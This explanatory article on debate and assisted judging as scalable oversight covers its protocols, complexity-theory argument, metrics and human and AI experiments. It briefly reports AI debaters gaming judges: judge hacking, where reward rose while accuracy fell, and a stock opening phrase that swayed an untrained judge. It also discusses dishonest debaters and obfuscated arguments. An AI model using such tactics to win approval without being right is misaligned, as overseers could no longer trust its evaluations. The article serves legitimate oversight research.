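# How debate and AI-assisted judging results change as models grow stronger

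## What do debate and assisted-judging experiments measure, and what counts as scale?

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue against each other about the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, decides between them. It is one method of scalable oversight, which aims to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger AI. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers have since tried it with human debaters, language models prompted to debate, and models trained to win.

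The proposal is meant to address a problem with grading. Developers shape a language model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the scores, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when an AI judge does. Both methods need scores that reflect the quality of the answers. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block. They cannot demonstrate a backflip in the robot's body, but they can recognize a good one. They can neither write nor check a proof thousands of pages long in unfamiliar mathematics, so they would give high scores to whatever looks right.

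Assisted judging is any set-up in which a judge decides with help from a model's arguments or critiques. The assisting model is usually about as strong as the system under review. Making the assisting model stronger could make its help better or more misleading.

### One question through five protocols

A protocol specifies who speaks, which answer each speaker argues for, and what the judge sees. Irving and colleagues illustrate theirs with the question of whether to holiday in Alaska or Bali. To make the question scorable, we can assume the experimenters know that Bali is the right answer, even though the traveller has no passport. The judge knows little except that Bali is warmer and is abroad.

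In direct answering, the judge picks an answer without help. It might choose correctly because of the sunshine or incorrectly because of the paperwork. Its accuracy is the baseline that any form of assistance should beat.

In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer that the experimenters assigned to it, and the judge can ask it questions. A consultant assigned to argue for Alaska over Bali will point out that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali. That sounds decisive, and nobody is present to mention that an expedited passport takes two weeks. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) runs every consultancy twice, once for each answer, so the consultant is wrong exactly half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes this harsh test as a worst case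 of human feedback, in which the feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to argue for. A judge who believes the consultant will be right if it has information about expedited passports and so argues for Bali, but wrong if it lacks that information and argues for Alaska. The judge's score now depends heavily on the consultant's knowledge.

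In a debate, the judge reads both cases. One AI argues for Alaska and raises the passport, and the other argues for Bali and brings up the expedited service. Khan and colleagues give each debater three turns of up to 150 words and a lone consultant three turns of up to 300, so the judge reads at most 900 words in either format. Their debaters write simultaneously in each round, while in other versions they take turns and the second speaker sees the first one's latest argument.

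In their 2018 design, Irving and colleagues let both players choose their answers, even the same answer, so that neither has to lie. In most later experiments, the experimenters assign opposite sides instead because they want to see whether a liar can win.

In proposer-critic debate, one AI writes its own answer ("Bali, with an expedited passport") instead of defending one of two ready-made answers, a second AI assesses or attacks it, and the judge rules on whether it is correct. The critic's incentives vary a good deal between studies. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic agree with the proposer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge casts eight votes, and the proposer's reward is the share it wins, while the critic's is the remainder. If six votes go to the proposer,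 it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so the critic gains only from rejections, regardless of its prompt.

### The 2018 argument as a claim about strength

Irving and colleagues (2018) base their case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If both players improve by the same amount, the liar finds subtler lies and the honest player finds subtler flaws. Verdicts then become more accurate if flaws are easier to find than lies are to build, and less accurate if the reverse is true. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

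The claim can fail in known ways. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified obfuscated arguments, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes as long, complicated chains of reasoning for a wrong answer, to which the honest side has no short reply. Irving and colleagues add that the players must be roughly matched, because a much stronger liar could tell lies its opponent cannot refute, and that the judge must be good enough. They expect that above some threshold of judging ability, only the players' capacity limits what debate can do, but they leave open whether people are above that threshold.

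The formal support for debate comes from an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Suppose a judge $H$ works in polynomial time, so its effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can answer any question $q$ in the class P by computing $H(q)$. If one AI supplies a piece of evidence $x$, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an $x$ such that $H(q,x)$ accepts?", which make up the larger class NP. If an opponent then replies with $y$, the question becomes "is there an $x$ such that $H(q,x,y)$ accepts for every $y$?" With polynomially many turns, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't tell whether a move was good, but can count the score after two masters have played on from it.

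That result assumes perfect play, which can take a great deal of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original framework needed an honest player who could simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. Their protocols require only polynomially many steps, even when the dishonest player can use exponentially many.

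The 2018 argument concerns trained players at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. A prompted model is not at that equilibrium, because it has not been rewarded for winning this judge's verdicts and still argues the way its earlier training taught it to. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their 2024 experiments as a proxy for debate between trained players. They also note that their debaters had been through RLHF that favoured honesty, which may handicap whichever one has to defend the wrong answer. So when that debater loses, the truth may have been easier to defend, or the model may just be bad at arguing for something false.

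Training debaters through self-play is not guaranteed to produce optimal play, as OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the public summary of the proposal, acknowledges. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, studied a later variant of the game and found that agents settled into degenerate strategies that exploited weaknesses in the player estimating the claims. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier theory analysed the game for a known judge and mostly ignored learning. In their model, a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what the debaters learn.

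### Hidden-text and open-information tasks

In 2018 hardly any AI systems outperformed people at tasks worth debating, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters more information than the judge, rather than better reasoning. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each digit. When the pixels were random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit in advance, then took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. The players could not lie about a pixel, and they chose their moves by searching ahead with full access to the judge, so the experiment tested near-optimal play.

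Hidden-text tasks apply the idea to language. Khan and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments). Only the debaters, not the judge, read the story. A tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text, which gave the judge a few facts to trust, much like the pixels.

In an open-information task, the judge sees everything the debaters see and differs from them only in ability. These tasks are usually mathematics, programming or logic problems. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used nine tasks, some open-information and some in which the debaters had information the judge lacked, because they expected future AI to know more than people and also to surpass them in reasoning and skill.

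Hidden-text and open-information tasks test different kinds of help. In a hidden-text task, even a debater identical to the judge in ability can help by supplying the passage that settles the question, so a gain may come more from access to evidence than from better checking. In an open-information task, the judge already has the evidence, and an argument helps only if it leads the judge to notice something it would have missed. Without help, a judge that can't see the text often does little better than guessing, while a judge given a mathematics problem may do quite well, which leaves less room for improvement.

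### Five things that papers call scale

A paper that reports how debate "scales" may have changed any of five things.

A study of scale may have used a stronger debater, as Kenton and colleagues (2024) did in one experiment that fixed the judge at Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 and varied the debater from the small Gemma 7B up to Pro 1.5 itself. It may have used a stronger judge, as the same team did in another experiment that fixed the debater at Pro 1.5 and varied the judge. It may have widened the capability gap, the difference in ability between the overseen model and its judge. It may also have optimised harder for persuasiveness or used models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.

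The first three are related arithmetically. Let $D$ be the debater's ability and $J$ the judge's, on a common scale, so that the gap is $D - J$. Raising $J$ alone also narrows the gap, so an experiment that varies only the judge cannot separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of the gap. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of design, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing in every debate before judges that include human non-experts and models ranging from small open ones to near-frontier ones. Separating the two explanations requires pairs in which debater and judge improve together, or many pairs with different combinations of debater and judge ability.

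Differences between tasks still make it hard to isolate the effect of the ability gap between debater and judge. Elasky and colleagues describe each pair by the share of problems each model solves alone. On competitive programming, one debater solved 73.7% and its judge 65.2%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, another debater solved 62.5% and its judge 12.5%. The second gap is about six times the first, but the type of problem also changed, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate the two effects with these pairs. Scale could also be measured by other abilities, such as spotting wrong answers, where the gap between debater and judge may differ.

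Optimising for persuasiveness usually means best-of-N sampling, which generates N arguments and keeps the one rated most persuasive. This substitute for training takes less compute and leaves the model unchanged. Sampling sixteen drafts instead of one doesn't give the debater more knowledge of the story, but it does make the judge more likely to receive a convincing argument. The same N may not apply the same optimisation pressure in different studies, because the rater also matters. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo score the drafts in place of a judge, while Kenton and colleagues (2024) had the debater model pick the best of its own four drafts.

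Parameter count is the loosest of the five. Companies often don't publish it, and a model's ability can change a great deal while its parameter count stays the same. In the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the model under training began slightly worse than its judge at solving the mathematics problems and soon overtook it, although neither network grew. Earlier work that Elasky and colleagues summarise also found that larger models were better at critiquing but their answers were harder to critique, so adding parameters has opposing effects.

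### What the experiments count

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. Measuring it requires an answer key, which real oversight would lack. Researchers use "persuasiveness" to mean win rate, which is how often the judge picks a given debater's answer and can be measured without a key. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues average each debater's win rate across both sides.

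Win rate can rise without judge accuracy rising, most obviously in consultancy. Suppose the judge believes a consultant arguing for the right answer with probability $p$ and one arguing for the wrong answer with probability $q$. If the consultant is assigned each side half the time, its win rate is $(p+q)/2$ and the judge's accuracy is $(p+1-q)/2$. If the consultant becomes more convincing by the same amount on both sides, its win rate rises but the judge's accuracy stays the same, and if it always wins, the judge's accuracy is 50%.

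To compare many debaters at once, researchers turn win rates into Elo ratings, the skill scores familiar from chess. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the expected win rate of the first is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated side 64%, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%. Only differences count, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ratings also depend on the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities would suggest, and suspected that the judges preferred models from their own family.

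Khan and colleagues then treat each debater as two players, one arguing for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, each with its own Elo rating. The correct-side advantage, $A$, is the first rating minus the second. When a debater meets a copy of itself, the judge's expected accuracy is $1/(1+10^{-A/400})$, which depends on $A$ but not on the debater's overall rating. If a debater gained 300 Elo points on both sides, the judge would be exactly as accurate as before. More persuasive debaters therefore make the judge more accurate only if $A$ also grows, and Khan and colleagues found that it did on their hidden-text task.

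Where each side is right half the time, a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%, and accuracy is a fair measure. Proposer-critic debate has no such balance. Take 100 proposals, 80 of them correct, and two invented judges:

| | Judge that accepts nearly everything | Judge that catches errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals accepted (TP) | 79 | 68 |
| Correct proposals rejected (FN) | 1 | 12 |
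| Wrong proposals accepted (FP) | 19 | 8 |
| Wrong proposals rejected (TN) | 1 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.11 | 0.42 |

Accuracy cannot tell them apart. Macro-F1, which Elasky and colleagues use, scores the judge separately on correct and on wrong proposals and averages the two. The score for correct proposals is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$; the score for wrong ones puts $TN$ in place of $TP$. The lenient judge gets 0.89 on the correct proposals and 0.09 on the wrong ones. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which Kenton and colleagues (2026) prefer, is

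$$\frac{TP\cdot TN-FN\cdot FP}{\sqrt{n_c\,n_w\,n_a\,n_r}}$$

Here $n_c$ and $n_w$ are the numbers of correct and wrong proposals, and $n_a$ and $n_r$ are the numbers the judge accepts and rejects. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the verdicts carry no information about correctness. It uses all four kinds of verdict in the table, so it falls if a judge drifts towards accepting everything or rejecting everything.

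This matters more as models improve. A judge that accepts every proposal has the same accuracy as the proposer. If a proposer that is right 80% of the time replaces one that is right 60% of the time, the judge's accuracy rises by 20 points even though it still accepts everything. Its macro-F1 would rise only from 0.38 to 0.44, and its MCC would stay at zero by convention. The two kinds of error also have different consequences. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model in training that flawed reasoning earns rewards, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

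Experiments that use debate to train a model can also measure the accuracy of the answers the trained model proposes. This matters because Irving and colleagues intended debate for training, and in use the system can give its answer without a debate. Kenton and colleagues (2026) therefore track reward, judge MCC and answer accuracy separately, and they keep the answer key out of the debate training. In their version without a critic, reward rose while judge MCC and answer accuracy fell. This is judge hacking, in which the model learns to win the judge's approval without being right. Their accuracy figure covers only the final answer, so a correct answer reached through bad reasoning still counts.

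Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, suggest the stricter standard of rating a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. A judge can do well on the arguments today's models produce and still fail this test if one false answer would persuade the judge more than any true one, because with enough training, models would eventually learn to give that answer.

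## What did the first experiments find with human and early AI debaters?

The belief that debate works better with more skilled debaters dates from 2022 and 2023, when researchers at New York University (NYU) and Anthropic tested debate on long texts. The NYU group began with human debaters because language models were not yet reliable enough at debating, as Bowman explained in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), a talk on both projects. The group used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. The questions were written so that skimming the story is rarely enough to answer them.

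### Judges who could open the story

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to read stories of about 5,000 words. The writers argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, in at most 500 characters, and attached one to three quotes from the story. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

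The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the full story and earned $0.40 for each correct verdict. Some saw only the story, some also saw quoted snippets, and some saw the story, snippets, and arguments. On the half of the questions with the best-vetted wrong answers, judge accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. The order was the same on the other questions, so the snippets helped judges but adding the arguments did not. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey had decided to ignore the arguments because they didn't trust them.

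The writers had worked independently, so none of them pointed out flaws in the opposing argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. One question asked what an alien ship was mainly concerned with. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically demand unharmed captives. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

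This time the team tried out 32 judges, kept the better half, and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with just the story and snippets, 72.8% with opening arguments added, and 72.2% with counter-arguments as well. These differences were not statistically significant. Bad writing is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement, because team members who read a sample of the arguments rated them above 7 out of 10 on average, and most counter-arguments did answer the arguments they targeted.

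### Hidden stories and competitive debaters

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let the judge read the story. Their 19 participants, who both debated and judged, included 12 undergraduates from NYU's competitive debate team. The two debaters wrote opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software checked were verbatim. A consultant, who argued alone, got twice the space. After every round, the judge could ask questions, and had to state a probability for each answer and decide whether to continue.

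Judges competed on a leaderboard for the highest average score, where the score for a session was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

Here $p$ is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% without asking for another round scores −1. The rule rewards honest probabilities and discourages the judge from prolonging the session until the debaters have quoted most of the story.

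The team then put GPT-4 in the debaters' place and kept human judges:

| | Human debaters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy in debate | 84% | 78% |
| Judge accuracy in consultancy | 74% | 80% |
| Judge accuracy when the consultant argued for the wrong answer | 60% | 87% |
| New quotation per round of debate, in characters | 362 | 127 |
| Judge's average score in debate | −0.89 | −1.20 |
| Judge's average score in consultancy | −1.24 | −1.16 |

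With human debaters, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04), and debate transcripts were about a third shorter. With GPT-4, debate had no advantage over consultancy. In debates, 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for humans. Only human debate gave judges a better average score than they would have received by answering 50% at the start and stopping there. In human consultancy and both GPT-4 settings, the penalties for extra rounds and confident mistakes outweighed what judges learned.

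Michael and colleagues also read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged the causes, often more than one per session. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had not presented important evidence when it was needed. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

From this they inferred that debate would produce fewer errors as debaters became more skilled, because a better honest debater would find the passage that the current one missed. They expected consultancy to produce more errors, since a better dishonest consultant would hide the passage more thoroughly and no opponent would be there to reveal it. The results were consistent with this, as accuracy with skilled people was six points higher than with GPT-4 in debate and six points lower in consultancy. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*,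 Julian Michael presented the result as evidence for using debate on hard tasks once models are strong enough, but cautioned that it came from a single domain.

### How well the inference holds up

The half about debate is weakly supported, because the six-point difference between the 154 human debates and the 87 with GPT-4 is only about one standard error. The six-point difference between the 96 human consultancies and the 76 with GPT-4 is also about one standard error. Debate's lead over consultancy was therefore 12 points larger with humans than with GPT-4, but the standard error is about 8 points, even if we treat all sessions as independent.

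The error analysis also has a gap, because it covers only wrong verdicts. It captures the honest debater's missed chances but leaves out debates that the judge got right only because the dishonest debater overlooked a better lie. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest debaters would also improve, and that their mistakes may account for some of the high accuracy. The counts are small, since each percentage is based on roughly 25 sessions. Many of the errors also had little to do with the debaters' skill. In 38% of failed debates the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before anyone could rebut anything.

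The evidence is stronger for the half about consultancy. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of sessions, compared with 13% for GPT-4, a difference of about three standard errors. Humans were probably also more convincing when they argued for the right answer. If half the consultancies were honest, judges believed honest human consultants about 88% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4. Judges were less accurate with human consultants than with GPT-4 because the humans' advantage was larger when they argued for the wrong answer.

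Michael and colleagues note that GPT-4's weakness as a liar may partly come from training for helpfulness and honesty, and that they may not have optimised its prompt enough, so it isn't clear that the model lacked skill. A later model did not share the weakness. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet steer quiz-takers towards assigned answers, and paid the people when they succeeded. Claude got quiz-takers to choose an assigned wrong answer 45.7% of the time, against 35.4% for people, and an assigned right answer 88.6% of the time, against 85.1%. With right and wrong assignments equally common, quiz-takers' accuracy was about 71% with Claude and 75% with people. Again, a more persuasive lone adviser made judges less accurate, though on general-knowledge and forecasting questions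 instead of a hidden text.

### Optimised debaters and a trained judge

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) used versions of Claude 2 in every role. The judge could not see the story. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, because models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with each other over several rounds. As in the NYU experiment, software checked the quotations.

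The debater's reward in reinforcement learning was the margin by which the judge favoured its answer over the other one, whether or not that answer was correct. The judge learned from the correct answers to 1,586 questions, and Radhakrishnan tested both models on 500 others. Best-of-N sampling made the debaters even more persuasive.

Both the debater and the judge improved with training. The optimised debaters gained about 100 Elo points, according to Bowman. Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% before training to 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. A "blind" judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed near 67%, so the gain in accuracy did not come from better guessing.

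Bowman summed this up by saying that the system got better at finding the truth even as the dishonest debater became more effective. That fairly describes the whole system, but the gain from 73.1% to 77.7% came from the judge, since each of the three accuracies averages over the same collection of weaker and stronger debaters. Radhakrishnan plotted judge accuracy against the debaters' Elo, found no strong trend, and thought the likely reason was the limited ability of the models of the time.

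In an early version of the experiment, a debater also gained Elo without arguing any better. Against a judge that was not being trained, it learned a stock opening for defending wrong answers, which was to say that the other choice might look correct at first glance but a closer look favours this one. The phrase swayed the judge. The problem went away once the judge was trained alongside the debater.

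### What changed besides skill

The NYU experiments found no effect in 2022 and a positive effect in 2023, but other things changed besides the debaters.

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's view of the story | Full text, 90 seconds | Full text, up to 5 minutes | Debaters' quotations only |
| Debate compared with | Snippets without arguments | Snippets without arguments | A lone consultant |
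| Rounds | One, no rebuttal | Two | 2.7 on average, ended by the judge |
| Quotation | Up to three 250-character snippets a side | The same, plus optional new snippets | Up to 250 characters a turn |
| Judge's incentive | Cash per correct answer | Cash, depending on confidence | Leaderboard rank, hourly pay |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 chosen from 32 | 19 people who also debated, with months of feedback |

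Time is an unlikely explanation. In a pilot for the one-turn study, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds made almost no difference, and the main judges typically finished in under a minute. The later judges also didn't see much more of the story. An average human debate in 2023 revealed 3.5% of it, or about 1,000 characters, while the snippets in the one-turn study could total about 1,200.

The judge's incentives do not look decisive either. In the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues made it more profitable for judges to abstain when unsure. Judges abstained more, but the arguments still had no significant effect. Nobody varied the debaters' incentives. In the 2023 study, there could always be another round in which the opponent exposed a lie, and Michael and colleagues think this made the arguments more reliable.

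The number of rounds probably matters less than one might expect. A second turn made no difference in the 2022 experiment, and Radhakrishnan's judge benefited from single arguments without rebuttals. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a later experiment with trained debaters, found that judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. Letting the judge ask questions may not matter much either. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters or read a finished transcript.

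Judge training is a more plausible explanation. In Radhakrishnan's figures, training alone improved an AI judge by 4.6 points. The evidence for people is weaker. Judges in the one-turn study improved by about four points with practice, whether or not they saw arguments. The participants in 2023 practised for several hours a week over several months and met to review debates that had gone wrong. No untrained group judged the same debates, so we can't tell how much of the 84% depended on training.

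The difference I would expect to matter most, if forced to bet on one, is access to the story.

 

Judges who could read the story could check claims against it, such as whether it has bounty hunters in it, and they were right 68% to 75% of the time without arguments. When judges couldn't read the story, their accuracy started near 50%. No experiment from these years changed only the judge's access to the story.

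The studies also used different comparison groups. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the quotations, while the 2023 study tested whether two opposed experts help more than one, so both results can be true. Michael and colleagues did not include judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments or the rest of the text, a group that would have connected the two comparisons. The consultants in the 2023 study quoted slightly more new text per round than the debaters, over more rounds, so the amount of evidence cannot explain debate's advantage, though hearing evidence chosen by both sides might.

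More recent work shows that people can benefit from debate without a hidden story or months of practice. Carro and colleagues had non-expert judges read fixed three-round debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy did not improve accuracy. The debater, Claude Opus 4.5, was far stronger than GPT-4 in 2023, which fits the skill explanation, but the experiment didn't include weaker debaters for comparison.

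To isolate the effect of debaters' skill, an experiment has to keep the judge, task and protocol fixed and vary only the debaters. Replacing people with GPT-4 nearly did this, but it also changed how willing the debaters were to lie and how much they quoted. The timing also differed, since human debates began in February 2023 and the AI debaters joined only in July. Radhakrishnan's plot of accuracy against Elo was a cleaner test, and it showed no strong trend. Khan and colleagues later ran a larger test with AI debaters at different levels of strength.

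## Do more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate?

More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate in the best-known test of this question. Khan and colleagues built 20 AI debaters of different strengths and had them argue about stories that the judge couldn't read. The debaters that won more often also led the judge to more accurate verdicts when each one debated a copy of itself. The experiments ran from November 2023 to January 2024, on models that are now several generations old.

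### Twenty debaters and a hidden story

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, as the NYU group had, and kept only those with a clear answer that was hard to find. Every reader with unlimited time had answered these questions correctly, but fewer than half of those given 45 seconds had. The questions were about stories, mostly science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s, that few judges would know. In each debate, one debater argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one.

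Debaters were prompted to open with context and evidence, attack the opponent's case in the second round, and answer the opponent's criticisms in the third. Before each turn, a debater could plan in a private scratchpad and list passages worth quoting. The quotation checker required a word-for-word match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

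The debaters were built on GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. To get a wider range of strengths, the team used two methods to improve the output of three of these models. In best-of-N sampling, the debater wrote up to 32 drafts, which GPT-4-Turbo rated without having read the story. In critique-and-refinement, a second model that had read the story wrote several critiques of a draft, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful one, and the debater revised its argument.

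The team ran a Swiss-style tournament, in which each round pairs debaters with similar records who haven't met yet. The four rounds took 40 matches, whereas pairing every debater with every other would have taken 190. In each match, the two debaters argued 291 questions and then swapped sides. The team then fitted Elo ratings to the win rates.

The study measured judge accuracy separately, by having each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. No question appeared in both parts, so quirks of particular questions can't alone explain the link between rating and accuracy. If ratings predict accuracy, developers could improve debaters by rewarding wins, even on questions nobody can answer.

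### How much the judges gained

With GPT-4-Turbo as the debater, choosing from 16 drafts, debate helped both kinds of judge:

| | No help | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 88% |
| AI judge (GPT-4-Turbo) | 48% | 76% |

Judges were less accurate when they heard from a single consultant than when they heard a debate. With a consultant, human judges scored 78% and the AI judge scored 54%. A GPT-4-Turbo judge with access to the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between guessing and reading the story.

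The team recruited 30 people for the human study through an annotation company and trained them for a week on easier questions, with the answers shown. It then kept 21, based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. Selecting on accuracy would have required an answer key, which real overseers of a stronger AI would not have. The main test covered 47 questions and produced 953 judgments.

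The judges also had a fair idea of when they were right. When the team kept only the verdicts on fixed debate transcripts that judges gave with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%. Combining the confidence-weighted votes of several judges raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

The unaided figure of 60% comes from a different batch of 24 questions, because a person who has already judged a question can't judge it afresh. Some of the 28-point gain could reflect easier questions in the main test. This probably explains little of the gain, since accuracy with fixed debates between GPT-4 models was between 86% and 92% on every batch the team tried.

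### Why winning and truth went together

More persuasive debaters make verdicts more accurate only if they gain more on the right side than on the wrong one.

Take two invented debaters. The weaker one has a rating of 50 when it defends the right answer and −50 when it defends the wrong one, so its correct-side advantage is 100 points. The stronger one has ratings of 250 and 50. It has gained 100 points as a liar but 200 as an honest debater, and its advantage is 200 points. When each debater meets its own copy, the Elo formula predicts these accuracies:

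| Correct-side advantage | Calculation | Predicted judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1/(1+10^{0})$ | 50% |
| 100 | $1/(1+10^{-0.25})$ | 64% |
| 200 | $1/(1+10^{-0.5})$ | 76% |
| 300 | $1/(1+10^{-0.75})$ | 85% |

These figures are the formula's predictions, not experimental results. In these predictions, each extra 100 points adds less accuracy than the last. By the same formula, the AI judge's measured accuracy of 76% corresponds to an advantage of roughly 200 points.

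In the same example, if the stronger debater defends the wrong answer against the weaker one, both have a rating of 50 and the judge does no better than chance. The improvement depends on both debaters getting stronger together, which happens automatically when they are copies of one model.

In the tournament, the models were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for models with higher overall ratings. Self-play accuracy also rose with rating. Khan and colleagues treated these results as only weak evidence that debate would favour the truth under optimal play, since none of their debaters was close to optimal.

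The debaters' use of quotations may explain why the honest side gained more. Stronger debaters used longer quotations and more verified ones, while weaker debaters tended to repeat themselves or misquote. Searching the story more thoroughly helps both sides find better evidence, but it usually helps the honest debater more because the story contains more evidence for the right answer.

Khan and colleagues read all 161 wrong verdicts in the human study and found a similar pattern. In 67% of these debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the question. In 26%, it had not properly answered its opponent. Judges were wrong in 12% of all debates, so poor quoting played a part in wrong verdicts in about 8% of all debates. If perfect quoting had corrected all of those verdicts and the dishonest debaters had not improved, accuracy would have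 risen from 88% to about 96%.

More persuasive debaters can improve judges' accuracy only up to a point. Another 26% of the failed debates involved answers that are hard to support with any quotation. And once honest debaters reliably find the decisive passage, further skill may help dishonest debaters more. The experiment could not show what happens at that stage, because models from 2023 still made basic reading mistakes.

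### The same debates before different judges

Khan and colleagues gave the tournament transcripts to Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as well. Accuracy rose with debater strength for all three judges, but GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate at every level. It also separated strong debaters from weak ones more sharply, as three of the matches show:

| Share of verdicts won by the first debater | GPT-4-Turbo judge | Claude 2.1 judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo judge |
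|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (32 drafts) against GPT-3.5-Turbo (8 drafts) | 82% | 75% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (16 drafts) against GPT-3.5-Turbo (1 draft) | 77% | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (16 drafts) against Claude 2.1 (16 drafts) | 54% | 57% | 55% |

In the first match, GPT-4-Turbo leads by about 260 Elo points under the strongest judge but only about 145 under the weakest. A judge that can't tell good arguments from bad ones shrinks every measured difference between debaters, including the one between the honest and dishonest sides. In the third match, GPT-4-Turbo as judge was slightly harder on its own copy than the other two judges were, which is some evidence against favouritism.

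Weak debaters probably still helped a strong judge somewhat. The GPT-4-Turbo judge was at chance without help, so the formula predicts a gain from any debater with a positive correct-side advantage. For people, who were already 60% accurate on their own, it predicts a gain only when the debater's advantage exceeds about 70 points.

Even the best debaters may not have made weak judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues wrote that debate beat the baselines with every judge, but in a forum discussion of the paper, Dan Valentine, who ran the human experiments, described a massive gain for GPT-4-Turbo, a slight one for Claude 2.1 and no clear signal for GPT-3.5.

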